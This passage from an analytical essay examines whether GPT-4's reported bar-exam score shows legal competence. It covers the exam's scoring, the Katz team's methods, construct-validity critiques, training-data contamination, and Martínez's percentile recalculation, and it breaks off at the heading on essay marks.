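# Does GPT-4's bar-exam score show legal competence?

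## The exam, GPT-4's score and the case that it shows competence

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. When OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, the company announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure, and many readers took it as a sign that software could now do legal work.

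Several critics disputed that reading, for different reasons that people often confuse. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna objected that an exam built for people does not measure the same thing in a program. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked whether the exam questions were in the model's training data, and doubted that we can learn much about professional work from professional exams. Eric Martínez, a researcher in law and cognitive science, recalculated GPT-4's ranking and got a much lower one. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same question arises for the models that replaced it.

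### The Uniform Bar Exam

Each US state decides who may practise law, and nearly all require an exam. By 2023 most used the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and coordinates. The exam is meant to test "knowledge and skills that every lawyer should be able to demonstrate" before getting a licence, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The typical candidate has spent four years at college, three at law school, and then weeks or months on a preparation course. About one in five candidates still fails at the first attempt.

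The exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half of the score comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects such as contracts, evidence and criminal law. Most questions tell a short story with a trap in it. In one published sample, a plaintiff sues in State A over an accident that happened in State C. The defendant lives in State B, and her only tie to State A is a week's vacation there each year. She left the objection that the court has no power over her out of her first answer to the lawsuit, and added it a week later. Should the court dismiss the case? It should, because her contacts with State A are too thin, but a candidate who half-remembers the rules may think she gave up the objection by raising it late. (GPT-4 ranked the right answer first and the trap second.)

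The other half of the score comes from two written tests. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE), worth 30%, has six questions of half an hour each. For each question, candidates read about a page of facts, identify the legal issues, and apply rules they have learned. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT), worth 20%, is closer to office work. It has two tasks of ninety minutes each. Candidates get a file of documents, such as interview notes and police reports, and a small library of statutes and cases, and they write something like a memo to a partner or a letter to a client. The library contains all the law they need, and the instructions warn them not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they remember.

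Because one sitting's questions may be harder than another's, the NCBE converts raw MBE marks into scaled scores that are comparable across sittings. Roughly 62% correct becomes about 136 points out of 200. State graders mark the written answers, commonly on a six-point scale, and the NCBE then converts those marks to the MBE's scale so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. The combined score is out of 400. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, and in early 2023 these ranged from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. The most common was 270, which eighteen states used. Jurisdictions generally set no minimum for any one part, so a candidate who does very well on the multiple-choice half can pass with mediocre essays.

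### How GPT-4 took the exam

OpenAI left the bar-exam testing to outside collaborators: Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law; his regular co-author Michael Bommarito; and Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of the legal technology company Casetext. They reported the results in a March 2023 preprint, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, and published a revised version under the same title in a Royal Society journal in 2024.

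Casetext had a stake in the outcome. On 1 March 2023 it had launched CoCounsel, an assistant that reviews documents and drafts research memos for lawyers. When GPT-4 came out two weeks later, the company confirmed that CoCounsel ran on it, as the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported. Two of the four authors therefore worked for a firm selling a product built on the model they were testing, and one of them, Arredondo, had co-founded the firm. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to check where the authors' own judgment entered the score.

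For the multiple-choice half, the team bought an official NCBE practice exam made up of past questions, sent GPT-4 the questions one at a time, and had a computer mark the replies against the answer key. The prompt told GPT-4 to respond as if taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. A second version also asked for a justification with legal authority. Both versions were "zero-shot", meaning that they included no worked examples. The team tried each at three settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and ran every combination three times. Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* counts eighteen runs in total.

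GPT-4 averaged 75.7% correct across them, against 68% for human candidates. Martínez later repeated the experiment with fifty sittings and got 75.6%, so this part of the result is very reliable. GPT-4's scores varied a good deal by subject, though. It answered 88.1% of the contracts questions and 85.2% of the evidence questions correctly, far above the human averages, but it scored below people in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. On about 15% of the torts questions, none of its three ranked choices was correct.

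The team used the real questions from July 2022 for the written half. Their one change was to give the model the parts of each question separately, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. A human candidate gets the whole question at once. Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, then agreed on scores by comparing the model's answers with good answers by real candidates that state bars had published. Colleagues who looked at samples gave scores as high or higher. Martínez has criticised this procedure, and the written score is clearly the less reliable half of the total.

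GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tasks, where 4 usually counts as a pass. Its best essay was on evidence, at 5.0, and its worst was on civil procedure, at 3.5. Katz and colleagues also report that GPT-4 wrongly divided the assets of an invalid trust and mishandled the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old property rule that law students dread.

The preprint breaks down the totals for GPT-4 and for ChatGPT, which at that time ran on the older GPT-3.5, as follows.

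| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (multiple choice) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| MEE (essays) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| MPT (performance tasks) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the total as 298, one point more than Katz and colleagues' 297. The difference is unimportant. Katz and colleagues explain that they calculated 297 using the average of all their multiple-choice runs, and that the best combination of prompt and settings would raise it to 298 or more.

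GPT-4's written mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and its 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tasks are also exactly 70% of the points available. The team seems to have converted the marks by simple proportion, whereas the NCBE would have rescaled them against the marks of everyone else who sat the exam. The figure of 297 is therefore an estimate of a UBE score, though GPT-4 would still pass if the estimate were considerably too high. With 157 points from the multiple-choice half, it needed 113 from the written half to reach 270, which by the same arithmetic is an average of about 3.4 out of 6.

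### The case for competence

Katz's university, Illinois Tech, made the boldest claim. It said in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that GPT-4's pass proved a program can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". Katz and colleagues wrote, a little more cautiously, that large language models "can meet the standard applied to human lawyers" in nearly all US jurisdictions.

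Both statements rest on an argument from licensing. States require people to show a minimum of knowledge and skill before they practise law, and this exam is a large part of how they show it. If 270 points are good evidence that a law graduate has that minimum, then anyone who thinks 297 points are no evidence at all in GPT-4's case needs to explain the difference. I think most readers would grant that this argument has force, but it is limited because the exam is only one of several conditions, as its proponents acknowledge in passing, and no state licenses anyone on a UBE score alone. Candidates normally need a law degree as well, and many states add a separate test of professional ethics.

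The written half of the UBE strengthens the case because it tests legal analysis and drafting, which makes GPT-4's result harder to dismiss as pattern-matching on four options. One of the July 2022 performance tasks asked for a memo on the annulment of a marriage, set in the invented states of Franklin and Columbia. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law governed the annulment, and that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not divide property outside Franklin, since it had no power over the wife, who lived elsewhere. ChatGPT got both points wrong. The team had expected the performance tasks to give GPT-4 the most trouble, because it would have to set aside the real law in its training data and use only the materials supplied, and the quality of the answers "somewhat surprised" them.

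Supporters of the case also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had "no specific training for these exams". A program coached for one test may be good at nothing else, so to them the absence of coaching suggests a broader skill with legal language. Arredondo, in an interview published as Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), attributed the gains to the size of the models more than to any fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow subject) for law. In his experience GPT-4 did better than smaller models that had been fine-tuned for law. An earlier experiment supports his view. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 200 practice questions with explanations, and it got worse.

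They also point to how quickly the models improved. In that earlier paper, GPT-3.5 reached 50.3% on the multiple-choice questions with its best prompt, compared with 25% for guessing. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a model would pass this half within eighteen months, and GPT-4 did so in under three. On the whole exam, OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 at around the 90th. No other exam in OpenAI's report shows a jump of that size. The two models got the same mark on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to graduate school, which is odd given such a large gain on an exam that is half writing.

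Finally, supporters argue that the score understates what the model could do. Katz and colleagues wrote that the results "highlight the floor, not the ceiling, of future application", because they had used simple prompts and given the model no tools, such as a way to look things up. That sentence is gone from the 2024 version, but the argument remains. Martínez's experiments partly support it. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy was 79.5% with worked examples in the prompt, above the published 75.7%, but only 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question.

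The supporters' claims about legal practice were more modest than the headlines. Katz and colleagues conceded that many real tasks demand more than the exam tests. They warned that GPT-4 might invent sources or misread facts, and said that a person should stay involved. They hoped it would be a "force multiplier", a tool lawyers could use to serve people who cannot now afford a lawyer. Arredondo, who had a product to sell, called GPT-4 the first model "smart enough" to power professional tools and added that it was "not a robot lawyer". OpenAI described the model in its announcement as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

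### Four claims in one headline

"GPT-4 passed the bar in the top 10%" combines several claims that need different evidence, and some can be true when others are false. A candidate who had memorised a leaked exam would still get a passing score, and a candidate with an average score can pass comfortably.

1. GPT-4 passed. This depends on the scaled score and, for the written half, on the graders. The margin over 270 is wide.
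2. It ranked in the top tenth. This depends on whom one compares it with. The preprint mentions a percentile only in a footnote, and its source turns out to matter a great deal.
3. It did not do so from memory. The worry here is contamination, the presence of the exam questions or close variants of them in the training data. If GPT-4 had already seen the answers, its score would tell us little about how it handles new problems.
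4. Passing shows legal competence, meaning the ability to do lawyers' work reliably, as distinct from answering exam questions about law. Even a perfect score, honestly earned, would not settle this. One would also need reason to think that the exam measures in a program what it measures in a person, and that those who do well on it go on to do well at the job.

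## Bender and Hanna's objection: a test built for people

Bender and Hanna dispute that passing the exam shows an ability to do legal work. Specialists in testing would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures in the kind of test taker who sits it. Nobody can observe legal competence directly, so examiners write questions that they think only a competent person will answer well, and then they need evidence that they were right. That evidence holds for the kind of people it came from. For example, an English vocabulary quiz may be a fair measure of verbal ability among children who grew up speaking English, but a clever child who arrived from Brazil last month will fail it, and the mark will mostly reflect how long the child has been in the country.

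Bender and Hanna were applying this idea to AI before ChatGPT existed. In the position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender, Hanna and colleagues discussed benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which researchers compare AI systems. They wrote that AI researchers prize a few famous benchmarks and treat a new high score as progress towards flexible, general AI. They doubted that any such benchmark measures ability in general. The bar exam has a definite purpose and a long record, which make it look like a better yardstick than a home-made benchmark, but that record comes entirely from people.

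### Which model they were talking about

Bender and Hanna made the argument mainly on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where they read AI announcements aloud and criticize them. Only one of the four relevant episodes from 2023 is about GPT-4.

In *Call the AI Quack Doctor* (17 February 2023), Bender and Hanna discussed ChatGPT's near-passing score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Hanna, who had trained as an emergency medical technician, joked that passing a test was apparently all it took to treat patients. Bender responded that tests are written to find out how much people have learned from their training. Examiners can't observe that learning directly, but the result gives them some confidence that a person is ready for the next stage. When a model gets the same share of questions right, Bender said, that "doesn't tell us that the large language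 model has acquired the skills". Bender also asked what PubMedGPT, a medical model from Stanford, was for, and why a licensing exam would show that it was good at that.

*Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT* (2023) discussed the bar exam on 3 March, eleven days before GPT-4's release. The guest was Kendra Albert, a lawyer who teaches at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. The discussion was about Bommarito and Katz's earlier experiment, in which GPT-3.5 took only the multiple-choice half of the exam and failed it. Bender said that even if the exam were a good one for people, passing it would not "make GPT-3 a lawyer".

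In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (7 April 2023), Bender criticised a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and again used the bar exam as a comparison. Bender said that one can argue about whether the exam suits humans, but that when a language model takes it, "nobody has shown that it maps to anything valuable or interesting". The remark applies to all language models, including GPT-4, though Bender did not make it about GPT-4's bar score in particular.

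In August 2023 Bender and Hanna returned to medicine in *Med-PaLM or Facepalm?*, with Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and data scientist at Stanford. They challenged Google's claim that its medical model had scored above the pass mark on "USMLE-style" questions. Bender pointed out that these questions are not the exam. In July 2024 Bender made the same complaint about AI benchmarks generally, telling The Markup that the makers of one popular test of language understanding "have not established that the benchmark actually measures understanding" (*Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, 2024).

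### A poor exam even for people

Albert's argument starts from how the NCBE has to write the multiple-choice questions. Many states share them, so they can't test points where state laws differ. They test general principles instead, and in constitutional law they test the settled parts, which lawyers seldom argue about. Candidates memorise these rules for two days of exams. A lawyer who relied on them in practice, without looking anything up, would be "probably doing a bad job". On the essays, Albert thought, a candidate can do fairly well by sounding vaguely like a lawyer. Albert therefore found it quite believable that GPT-4 would pass, essays included, so its pass eleven days later did not undermine this argument.

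Albert also suggested, labelling it wild speculation, that GPT-3.5 did relatively well on evidence because questions on that subject tie particular words closely to particular rules, which should help a program that guesses likely words. GPT-4's results only partly fit this explanation. Evidence was its best essay and one of its best multiple-choice subjects, but its multiple-choice score was higher on contracts, where Albert thought words and rules were less closely tied.

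Exam questions also supply the facts, but in practice a defence lawyer may have to interview witnesses, or hire an investigator to do it, before having any facts to apply the law to. Daneshjou made the same complaint about medical exams. The patient in an exam question comes with symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results that all point to one diagnosis, whereas a doctor treating a real patient has to gather information over time and act while still unsure.

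Bender asked Albert whether some people do well on the bar exam and turn out to be bad lawyers, or whether it is only that some good lawyers do badly. The difference matters for GPT-4 because if the exam failed many good lawyers but never passed a bad one, a pass would still be strong evidence of competence. Albert thought there were probably people who memorise well and then go into work, such as mediation, where memorising doesn't help.

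The most direct evidence comes from Nevada, which used the MBE and the MPT together with its own essays. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) compared the first-attempt scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges, who rated them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, using examples of behaviour for each level. When a lawyer's exam score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the step from average to ahead of five in six candidates, judges' ratings were about 0.2 points higher, supervisors' were 0.1 higher and peers' were no higher. The total score explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of about 0.35. According to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where two of the researchers work, nearly half of those who failed at first did at least as well in practice as those who passed. One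 would expect about half if the exam had nothing to do with practice.

These numbers probably understate how useful the exam is. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed, so it left out the people who never do, and the lawyers chose their own raters. A weak relationship among licensed lawyers is compatible with a useful minimum standard, but it is a poor basis for inferring competence from a high score. Richard Trachok, who chairs Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners and worked on the research, and David Faigman, the law school's dean, wrote in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that "we have mistakenly placed our reliance on the bar exam" as the only measure of minimum competence.

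Other researchers have studied misconduct instead of skill, with conflicting results. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, found that California lawyers with lower bar scores were more likely to face discipline at some point, and warned that a lower pass mark would mean more malpractice. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied four states that in the 1980s stopped letting some law graduates skip the exam. Lawyers who had never taken it received public sanctions at about the same rate during the first ten years of their careers as those who had. Discipline is a crude measure, since about one American lawyer in four hundred received any in 2019, often for things the exam doesn't cover, such as failing to keep clients informed.

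Some of this criticism has already changed the exams. The NCBE planned to introduce the NextGen bar exam, a successor to the current one, in July 2026, with more weight on practical skills. Scott and colleagues expected their findings to apply to NextGen too, because it keeps multiple-choice questions and performance tasks, and candidates still have to memorise rules and work against the clock. Nevada is going further. In May 2025 its Supreme Court approved a new licensing system in which candidates will also work with clients under supervision (Weatherford, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, 2025). Washington State is preparing to license some lawyers on a portfolio of their work. The usual exam "bears little resemblance to the actual practice of law", according to Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026). Supervised work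 and portfolios would address most of Albert's complaint, more than NextGen does.

### Why a good exam might not carry over

Bender's own argument would survive a perfect bar exam. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

1. An exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work, in an artificial form.
2. Examiners infer the rest from what they know about people. A graduate who can apply the rules of evidence to a page of facts can usually also read a long contract without losing the thread, notice that a client's dates don't add up, and admit to not knowing something.
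3. These abilities go together in people because of how people grow up and learn law. A language model gets its answers by another route, from patterns in an enormous amount of text, so it may have one of the abilities without the others.
4. Until somebody checks whether they also go together in models, a pass gives no reason to expect the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor, crediting Bender, reached the same conclusion in AI as Normal Technology's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, and explained why exams are likely to overstate a model's competence. A model's training text is so vast that it includes something close to almost any exam question, so the model can get by on shallower reasoning than a person would need. They also argued that bar exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skill, and so "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good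 at".

The exam's weighting matters more for a model than for a person, as an invented example shows. Suppose the exam is 80% knowledge and 20% practical skill, while the job is 30% knowledge and 70% skill. A graduate who would score 70 for both knowledge and skill gets 70 on the exam and 70 at work, so the exam predicts the graduate's work accurately despite its different weights. A model with 90 for knowledge and 40 for skill gets 80 on the exam, 10 points more than the graduate, but only 55 at work, 15 points fewer.

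GPT-4's results give this account mixed support. As expected, the model did better on the multiple-choice half than on the written half. But within the written half, it did equally well on the essays, which required it to recall the law, and on the performance tasks, which didn't. If GPT-4 had relied mainly on remembered rules, it should have scored lower on the performance tasks.

The bar examiners' response came from Oranje (2023), who directs the NCBE's assessment programmes and was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 hadn't got a perfect score. Oranje reasoned that an AI model combines the expertise in its training data, and that anyone with access to all the world's legal expertise should be able to answer every question. The article contains no defence of the exam as a measure of a program's competence. Oranje comes close to conceding Bender's point by treating a machine's score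 as disappointing when the same score would be excellent for a graduate.

Researchers have started to collect evidence on what Bender says "nobody has shown." Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning, its rankings should match those of other reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of benchmarks for something else. But rankings on tests of supposedly different capabilities often agreed about as closely as rankings on tests of the same one. One benchmark of social bias tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other measures of bias.

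Bender could fairly take this as support, because a benchmark's name is evidently a poor guide to what it measures. But the same result makes it harder to call the scores meaningless. When models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others, the tests probably measure some real difference between the models. It is unclear whether that difference matters to a client, because Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply.

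### No evidence of competence, or evidence of none?

The claim that the score doesn't show GPT-4 can do legal work is easily confused with the stronger claim that GPT-4 can't do legal work. Bender holds something close to the stronger claim as well. Google had written that its sample question called for complex reasoning about a diagnosis. Bender replied in *Med-PaLM or Facepalm?* that for a language model, answering means "extruding text that matches one of the multiple choice inputs, period".

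The validity argument doesn't get anyone that far. If a bathroom scale is broken, its reading is no evidence that you weigh 70 kilos, and no evidence that you don't. To show that a model lacks competence one needs a separate argument, and Bender's is that these systems only predict which text comes next. That is a fair description of what they do, but it leaves open what a program has to work out in order to predict the right answer to a problem it hasn't seen. One listener joked that if you cut up an answer key and dropped the pieces into a fishbowl, the fishbowl would qualify as a doctor too. It would, if someone reached in and picked out the right piece for each question. With a model nobody does the picking. (Had it seen the questions before, the joke would be fairer, and both Bender and Daneshjou suspected leaks of that kind.)

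The computer scientist Samuel Bowman had warned about this sort of overreach in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), arguing that researchers who respond to hype by understating what language models can do lose credibility and leave everyone less prepared for systems that work. His warning applies to a flat claim that models have no legal ability, which a better model may prove false, but not to the claim that nobody has yet checked what a bar score means in a model, which doesn't depend on what the model can do.

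Supporters of the score can ask why a 270 should be evidence of a graduate's competence if a 297 isn't evidence of GPT-4's. Albert can reply that neither score is strong evidence. Anyone who thinks the exam works well for people needs Bender's reply instead, which is that a graduate also has years of training and ordinary human abilities, and the state relies on those too. The Nevada results make this more plausible, because if exam scores are so loosely related to how well new lawyers work, much of the public's protection must come from something other than the exam.

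The performance tasks give supporters a better argument. A memo to a partner is simplified legal work, so someone who reads a good memo by GPT-4 has seen it do a small part of the job, without relying on a theory about which abilities go together in people. To that extent, the claim that "nobody has shown that it maps to anything valuable" is too sweeping. But there were only two such tasks, and the study's own authors marked the answers. A realistic task may also be a poor predictor. In Nevada, performance-test scores explained at most 3% of the variation in lawyers' ratings, compared with up to 10% for the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because two tasks are too few to measure anyone reliably.

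More recently, in *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* (2026), recorded on 2 February, the hosts emphasized a different objection while discussing doctors who consult ChatGPT about their patients. Hanna still complained that evaluations of medical chatbots are weak. Bender added that a company can change its product after someone has tested it, and said the main trouble was that "there's no accountability for the answers", rather than that the answers are unreliable. The same objection applies in law. A client whose lawyer gives ruinous advice can complain to the state bar, which can take away the lawyer's licence. A higher exam score would not give a chatbot's client anyone to complain about.

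## Whether the score is sound: contamination and the percentile

Bender's objection would apply to any language model's bar-exam score. Other critics have questioned GPT-4's score in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether the model had seen the questions before, and Martínez asked which test-takers it had outscored.

### Memorised coding problems

The best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised test questions comes from programming. Codeforces, a website that hosts coding contests, dates its problems, which makes it possible to compare GPT-4's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff in September 2021. Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested problems published closer to the cutoff. They reported in AI as Normal Technology that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems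 from before 5 September 2021 and solved none from after 12 September. Easy problems don't become much harder in a week, so memorisation is the obvious explanation. Given only a problem's title and no internet access, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one.

All of this concerns coding rather than law. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI had probably failed to avoid contamination on its other exams too, but they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date and repeat the experiment. In a footnote, they named the bar exam as the only exception. Because OpenAI had mentioned help from Casetext and from CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, they inferred that these collaborators had written a new exam. They were wrong, since the multiple-choice half consisted of past questions, but the bar questions were still better protected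 against contamination than most.

### When the questions became public

In their 2022 experiment with GPT-3.5, Bommarito and Katz used a paid practice exam dated 2019, well before the training cutoff. For GPT-4, the team switched to a newer set of questions, which the NCBE (2021) put on sale for $100 on 1 December 2021, shortly after the cutoff. The essays and performance tasks came from the July 2022 exam, about ten months after the cutoff.

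The dates suggest, but don't quite prove, that GPT-4 had not seen any of this material. OpenAI notes that the training data contains "a small amount of more recent data". Also, although the practice exam was new, the NCBE took all 200 of its questions from earlier bar exams, while promising that none had appeared in its other study aids. Candidates had therefore already read the questions, and some may have described them online before September 2021.

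The written half of the exam is less likely to be contaminated than the multiple-choice half, though its marking is more doubtful. State bars posted the written questions and sample answers, but only after the exam. If one accepts the marks GPT-4 got, its performance also did not collapse on these questions as it did on Codeforces.

GPT-3.5 took both practice exams, so its results offer a small further check for contamination. Katz and colleagues report that it averaged 42–46% on the set dated 2019 and 45.1% on the newer one. If it had memorised the older set, we would expect a lower score on the newer one. This is weak evidence about GPT-4, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and a larger model may memorise more.

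### How OpenAI looked for copies

OpenAI searched its training data for the exam questions. It stripped out spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them had an exact match. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a copy with the names and numbers changed.

How much OpenAI's check would miss depends on how often the copy differs from the original. Suppose someone has altered one character in every 100, at regular intervals. A random 50-character string then has a 50% chance of falling between two alterations and matching. OpenAI misses the copy only if all three strings fail to match, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so it would catch the copy about 87% of the time. If the alterations come every 50 characters or closer, every string contains at least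 one, and OpenAI never catches the copy. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words, so a light paraphrase would be enough to avoid detection.

The search found no contamination for the bar exam (a rate of 0%), which is good evidence against a near-verbatim leak. If the training data had held just three questions in the lightly altered form of the first example, the chance of missing all three would have been about one in 500. The result is also reassuring about the essays, since anything copied from a state bar's website would have been word for word. It is much weaker evidence against leaks of multiple-choice questions that candidates retold from memory, because those would be paraphrases.

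Katz and colleagues write that OpenAI ran the contamination check on each question they used. OpenAI's own table is less clear, because it lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, which is the maximum score, when the real number is 208. OpenAI also did not search the data from the later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers, though it thought that data was unlikely to contain exam questions because the data set is far smaller.

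On the LSAT, the entrance test for law school, OpenAI flagged 39% of the questions. When OpenAI removed them, GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169, because it had answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others. Having seen a question is unlikely to make it harder, so the flagged questions may have been more difficult to begin with. The training data may also have contained their wording without the answers, since OpenAI compared only the questions. On the multiple-choice part of a school exam in English literature, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, answering 76% of them correctly and 60% of the rest.

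OpenAI concluded from these mixed results that contamination had little effect overall. That is reasonable for the copies it found. But any paraphrased copies it missed would have stayed among the "clean" questions and raised the score there, so the comparison can't rule them out.

The same worry applies to medical exams. In the episode *Med-PaLM or Facepalm?*, Bender and Daneshjou suspected that vignettes, the short patient stories in exam questions, had leaked into training data. Google's check for Med-PaLM, also discussed in the episode, looked for overlaps of 25 words, so a copy with one word changed in every 25 would go undetected.

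Nori and colleagues (2023), in a study by Microsoft and OpenAI, took a better precaution by testing GPT-4 on USMLE questions behind a paywall. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this makes memorisation less likely. GPT-4 still exceeded the pass mark, according to the summary in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots’ competence in economics*. The bar team's multiple-choice questions were also behind a paywall. A paywall blocks most automated copying, but a paying customer can still post the questions elsewhere.

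### How similar is too similar?

Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred a check based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A paraphrase and its original have similar embeddings. Someone would then have to decide how similar two texts' embeddings must be for one to count as a copy of the other, and they concede that there is no objective answer.

They go further, arguing that training on exam questions of any kind might make a model look more useful than it is, because any two bar-exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. This objection is hardly about leaks. Human candidates also train on old questions, and the NCBE sells them a pack of more than 900, yet nobody calls that cheating. If the same practice is suspect in a model, the reason must be that the model's score is then weaker evidence of its other abilities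 than a human's score would be, which is Bender's objection again.

The evidence is against the narrower claim that GPT-4 passed by recalling these particular answers. A few retold multiple-choice questions may have helped it, but only a very large number could explain a score 27 points above the usual pass mark.

### The top tenth of whom?

The percentile is much less well supported. The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the UBE, and OpenAI explains where most of its other percentiles came from but cites no source for this one. The closest thing to a source is a footnote in the 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues. The footnote mentions a chart "from a recent exam administration" and puts GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile.

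In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez looked for the chart behind the percentile claim. The best-known percentile charts online come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The February 2019 chart places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, which is consistent with the claim, though Martínez can't prove that the claim was based on it.

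Most law students graduate in time for the July exam, and many of those who fail it retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse, which lowers the group's scores. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February, which would fail in most states, and about 282 in July. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10% of test takers" was accurate for the February group.

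Martínez compared the same score with three other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from another Illinois chart. The last two rows are Martínez's own estimates, because no official figures exist. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he said at a New York State Bar Association course that first-time candidates seemed the most accurate comparison group or, for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers, those who passed.

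Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and promised to clear up "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. The main text of that version gives GPT-4's total score without a percentile.

### Do Martínez's estimates hold up?

Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Two numbers define such a curve: the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The NCBE puts the written half on the same scale, so he doubled this to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

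No one publishes the standard deviation, so he worked it out from New York's pass mark and pass rate. It equals (*x* − *μ*) / *z*, where *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average score, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of a bell curve.

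These assumptions are rough, but the percentile hardly depends on them. With a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile, and with 40, at the 60th. It would be at the 90th only if the average first-time candidate scored about 253, which is a failing score in every UBE state.

To get the figure for those who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, who make up 31% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 outscored 62% of the full group, so among the remaining 69% it outscored

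(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but in Martínez's table that is the value for a score of 300. The right figure for GPT-4's score of 298 is the 45th. The choice of pass mark matters more than this error. In a state that passes candidates at 260, only 22% of them fail, and the same calculation puts GPT-4 at the 51st percentile. Martínez calls those who passed on their first attempt "qualified attorneys", but this leaves out lawyers who passed on a later one. They probably scored lower on average, so GPT-4 would rank a little higher among all new lawyers.

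The paper's most striking number, the 15th percentile for the written half, is also its least reliable. States set a pass mark only for the whole exam, so Martínez had to invent one for each half. He assumed that everyone with a written score below 135 had failed, and removed them. He admits that this assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to cancel out.

Some people pass with weak essays because they did well on the multiple-choice questions, while others with better essays fail. An estimate that assumes the people who passed are those with the best essays wrongly leaves out the first group and includes the second. Correcting this can only improve GPT-4's rank. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, for instance, its written answers come out at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still poor.

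The prompt makes a bigger difference than any of this. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4's multiple-choice score ranked at the 48th percentile when Martínez gave it only the question, and at the 82nd when he added worked examples. Changing the temperature had no significant effect. With the written score held constant, the better prompt would raise GPT-4's total from 290 to 304. Both totals pass comfortably, so the pass is a much more robust result than any particular percentile.

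### The essay marks

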